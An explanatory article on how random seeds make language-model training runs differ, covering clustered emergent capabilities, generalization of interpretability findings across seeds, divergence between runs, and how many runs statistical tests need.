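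$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_{i < |x|} L\big(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}), x_i\big)$$

$L$ is the loss of model $f$ on token $x_i$ given the correct preceding tokens, and $X$ is the set of test problems. The researchers used the worst token because a model that fails on long sums may still get most digits right, and an average over all digits would hide the failure. The two clusters remained under this score, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities.

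The clusters can appear suddenly as models get larger, rather than gradually separating. In the smallest models, no run could add the longer numbers. A group of highly successful runs appeared once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. Success became the most common outcome only in larger models.

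The research partly supports the idea of a threshold in scale, but puts it below the size at which a single run would usually reveal the capability. The change is sudden only in that it happens between neighbouring sizes in the experiment, and going from one head to two doubles a model's width. Even 200 failures in 200 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.5%, so a few small models might succeed if someone trained thousands.

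On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as four-layer models became wider. Successful models, here those scoring above 50%, kept improving throughout. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, so relying on it alone could make wider models seem worse at counting even when they had learned the task.

### Multiple choice and grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained each whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. They did this 80 times for most settings and 20 times for some of the larger model's data mixtures.

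When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. The larger model scored in that range in every run at 10%. The losses on MMLU also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The losses on the training data had only one smooth peak.

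A model that guessed among four options would score about 25%, so scores near zero mean that the model wasn't giving valid answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between the clusters to the answer format. Based on the conditional analysis, models in the lower cluster may have had as much knowledge as the others. All 80 copies also got most of their parameters from one original training run, so the experiment measures the role of chance in relearning a format more than in acquiring knowledge.

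The grammar experiment has neither problem, because Zhao and colleagues trained its models from scratch, with 80 runs per setting. The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" None of the questions in the training data distinguished between the two rules, although other sentences favoured one or the other.

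On test sentences that distinguished the two rules, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%, so these models applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average of 80% across six-layer models could therefore mean that four in five runs learned the right rule perfectly and the rest scored 0%, with no run scoring near 80%.

These were all small models, and the addition and counting models learned only those tasks. The tests also went beyond the training data, where earlier research had found the largest differences between runs. Scores on a benchmark that averages thousands of questions on many skills may vary much less between runs, because runs that fail at different skills can still have similar averages. The conference summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* says that we "shouldn't trust a single model" to show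 what a given size can do. The results justify that advice for single skills at model sizes near where runs begin to learn them, but they don't show how wide that range of sizes is for frontier models.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* gives some evidence from ordinary language models. Some of the smaller Pythia models had not learned the repeated-sequence task by the end of training, but all ten runs at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers used simple tasks and models with under a billion parameters, and say the pattern may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities.

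Further training can magnify the differences. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times with random rewards, each time on the same stored answers from an earlier checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to an average of 18%, but the best run reached 80%, so a researcher who had trained only that run would have reported a much larger gain.

### Where runs agree

If every result depended on the seed, researchers would learn little from studying one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which findings about the inside of one model should hold for others. The answer depends on what it means for two models to have the same mechanism, and Trott suggests five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

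- **Functional:** parts of both models do the same job.
- **Developmental:** the parts form at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- **Relational:** they interact with other parts in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they have a similar geometric arrangement in the network's weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The mechanism was an attention head that looks at the immediately preceding token. If $a_{i,j}$ is the attention that a head gives from token $i$ to token $j$, its average attention to the preceding token in a text of $n$ tokens is

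$$\bar{a} = \frac{a_{2,1} + a_{3,2} + \dots + a_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

Trott calculated this at 16 checkpoints, using sentences from ten English stories, and took the highest value among each model's heads. This maximum began to rise around step 1,000 in all four model sizes, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

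The position of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the layer varied more between model sizes. A claim about when this kind of head forms would therefore generalize better than a claim about which layer it is in.

Some of the agreement on timing may come from how it was measured. The gaps between checkpoints double up to step 512, and checkpoints are sparse after step 1,000, so two onsets a few hundred steps apart could look the same. Curves that all start low, rise once and level off also tend to correlate strongly. But other research supports some regularity. In the onset-forecasting study, all 30 small transformers acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

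Trott accepts that this was an easy case, since looking at the previous word helps with nearly all text and the models shared their design and data. Trott chose it deliberately, because findings that didn't generalize here would be unlikely to generalize in harder cases. The study measured only where the heads directed attention and did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions.

Another objection is that automated tools may soon be able to examine every new model directly, which would make generalization unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the findings agree and differ. That gives scientists a good reason to want a theory, but a developer that could fully examine its own model would need it less.

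### How runs grow apart

Two models can reach the same score in different ways. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models with different seeds gave to every possible next token. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, and measured the difference between two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

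$$\text{KL} = \sum_{s} p_\theta(s)\, \log \frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)}$$

The sum covers every token $s$ that could come next, and the result is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every token. Suppose both models give the right word a probability of 0.5. One gives 0.4 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", while the other gives 0.1 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". Their losses are identical, but the divergence between them is about 0.42 nats.

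Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the differences between seeds went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models gave roughly equal probabilities to all tokens.
2. Until about step 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each word is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they grew apart quickly as they began to use context.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

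The larger models converged faster in the last phase. The smallest hardly converged, and finished about as different from one another as they had started. Yet every model's loss fell throughout, even during the phase when the models were diverging.

That phase covers the same steps as the rise Trott measured. Together, the two studies suggest that Pythia models begin to use context at about the same points in training but make different predictions from it. They could therefore gain a skill at about the same time and still give different answers to many questions that test it.

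The disagreement was greatest on rare words, where the models' predictions ended up further apart than before training. The models agreed much more on frequent words and on function words such as "the". Scores on a benchmark full of specialised vocabulary might therefore vary more with the seed than scores on a test of basic grammar, although Fehlauer and colleagues did not compare benchmarks. They used a small sample of English text, but found broadly the same phases on a test of grammatical sentences. A different family of models, MultiBERT, also showed the last two phases, but had no checkpoints early enough to show the others.

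### The smallest possible p-value

Suppose Ingrid wants to know whether a change to the training data improves the test score. She trains three models with the change and three without, and each model with the change scores higher than every model without it. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the ranking of the scores. There are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to choose which three of the six ranks belong to the changed models. One puts them in the top three places and another puts them in the bottom three, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest two-sided p-value the test can give with three models in each group, however large the difference in scores.

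Ingrid could also train the models in pairs, for example by giving both members the same starting parameters. Fisher's sign-flip test uses the difference within each pair. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains the test with paired data that Charles Darwin collected. If the change has no effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the share of all sign combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. With $F$ pairs there are $2^F$ combinations, and reversing every sign gives an equally extreme total, so the p-value cannot be below $2/2^F$, as *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) notes.

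| Runs per group, or pairs | Lowest p-value, two separate groups | Lowest p-value, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

At the 0.05 level, Ingrid would need at least four runs per group or six pairs for a significant result to be possible. The actual p-value can be much higher than the smallest one the sample size allows. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) compares two methods on the same five trained language models. One method had the lower average error, but it did better on only three models, and the sign-flip p-value was 0.75.

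A t-test has no such floor, because it uses the size of the gap between the groups as well as the ranking. It gets this extra sensitivity by assuming that scores are normally distributed across runs. Three runs are too few to check this assumption, which would be badly wrong for a skill whose scores form two clusters.

### How many runs to train

An experiment can have enough runs for a significant result to be possible but too few to make one likely. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a training method with four alternatives, and a test with five seeds found no significant difference in one noisy environment. Simulations based on those seeds showed that, if the alternatives' worst results were 1.5 times as bad, a test would detect the difference only 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. With fifteen seeds, the method was significantly better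 than each alternative (p < 0.002).

The minimum detectable effect also depends on the unit of analysis. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), another comparison of training methods, a test on 128 questions could detect a difference as small as about 12 percentage points between two particular models. When the unit was the training run, with three pairs of runs, the minimum ranged from 8 to 36 points, depending on how much the runs varied. Treating the questions from all three seeds as 384 independent pairs would give a minimum of 7 points, which the paper calls optimistic.

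This many runs are practical only for small models. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 addition models at each of 14 sizes. Each of these 2,800 runs took up to six hours on a single graphics processor, for a total of up to 16,800 hours. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, trained three copies of GPT-2-small on each of 96 artificial languages, or 288 models in all. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses three to five seeds per size in its main experiments for models of up to 64 million parameters, but only one to three at 163 and 431 million. The evidence about seeds is therefore weakest for larger models, which are the ones people most want to know about.

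Researchers can save compute by repeating only some of the runs. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) estimates the variation between seeds from five tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens) and applies the estimate to the rest. For its main comparisons, it counts a difference between two runs as larger than chance if the difference is at least about twice the standard deviation expected for such differences. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the threshold is about $2.8\sigma$.

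An estimate of how much scores vary between seeds in one setting applies to others if the seed matters about equally in all of them. This assumption fails near the model size at which a capability first appears. Scores vary widely at a size where half the runs succeed, but hardly at all at sizes where all runs fail or all succeed. An estimate from large, reliable models would therefore be too low for a smaller one, and a lucky success in the smaller model would look like a real effect.

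Researchers can also use public collections of models instead of training their own. Pythia, for example, includes ten runs at each of its smaller sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* uses one release of each model in its main analyses, then repeats the analysis of the smallest model's development on all its other seeds. These runs share their design and training data, so agreement among them supports a claim about Pythia's recipe but provides little evidence about other model families.

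When only one run per setting is possible, researchers can still describe what happened. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) presents its comparisons as descriptive and calls for at least five seeds before anyone draws firm conclusions. Testing many training steps from the same two runs does not replace additional seeds, because neighbouring steps are not independent.

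### Models as a random factor

Researchers who have several runs can include them in a mixed model, like the one NIST uses for questions. A simple version for the score of run $r$ on question $q$ is

$$s_{rq} = \mu + u_r + v_q + \epsilon_{rq}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the recipe, $u_r$ is how much better or worse this run is than average, $v_q$ is how easy the question is, and $\epsilon_{rq}$ is everything else. Treating runs as a random factor means regarding the values of $u_r$ as draws from a distribution. If their standard deviation is 10 points, they contribute 10 points to the standard error of $\mu$ with one run, 5 with four runs and 2 with 25, however long the test is.

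This statistical model describes typical variation well, but not scores that fall into two clusters. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, $\mu$ is 50%, which no run is likely to score. The share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs would be more informative.

The choice of random factor also needs thought. Trott's regressions of onset on model size include a random term for each seed number, which groups models of different sizes that share a number. The same seed number gives unrelated starting parameters at different sizes, so this term may capture little unless models with the same number were also trained on their data in the same order.

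When a claim is about language models in general, each model counts as one observation, and researchers rarely have enough models. According to *GYROval*, a common rule of thumb calls for about 50 clusters (here, models), and tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises researchers with very few models to limit their conclusions to the models they tested.

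The models aren't independent samples either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that many learned from similar data, and that newer ones learned partly from text written by other models. Twenty models that share most of their training data may provide little more evidence than a few unrelated ones. Trott adds that developers build models for commercial or research purposes, so the available ones don't represent the full range of possible models.

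### When one case is enough

Some claims don't require a sample of models. The same framework distinguishes existential claims, such as "there is a model that can do this", from claims that no model can. A single success proves the existential claim and refutes the other. For example, PaLM's success on the Word in Context test was enough to show that a left-to-right model can do the task.

The one success has to be genuine, so it still needs to be checked for chance levels, answer patterns and lucky checkpoints. It also shows only that success is possible. If one run in 50 learns a skill, that disproves the claim that models of this size can't learn it, but another run will probably fail to learn it.

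A single failed run shows that a training recipe doesn't always produce a capability, but it is weak evidence that the recipe cannot produce it. If 40% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about 22% of the time.

To argue that no run can succeed, researchers need many failures or a reason why success is impossible. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, every one-layer model failed on sequences longer than the training length, whatever its width, although all did almost perfectly at the training length. After 250 failed runs at a given width, the success rate for that width is probably below 1.2%, but this bound applies only to the training method they used. The alternative suggested in the framework is to reason about the model itself, which might show, for example, that a one-layer network cannot carry out the necessary steps.

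A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know only what that model can do. If the model can help someone build a weapon, it doesn't matter that most other random seeds would have produced a harmless one. A reassuring result also applies only to the model tested, so if the developer trains another model with the same recipe and a new seed, it has to test that model too.
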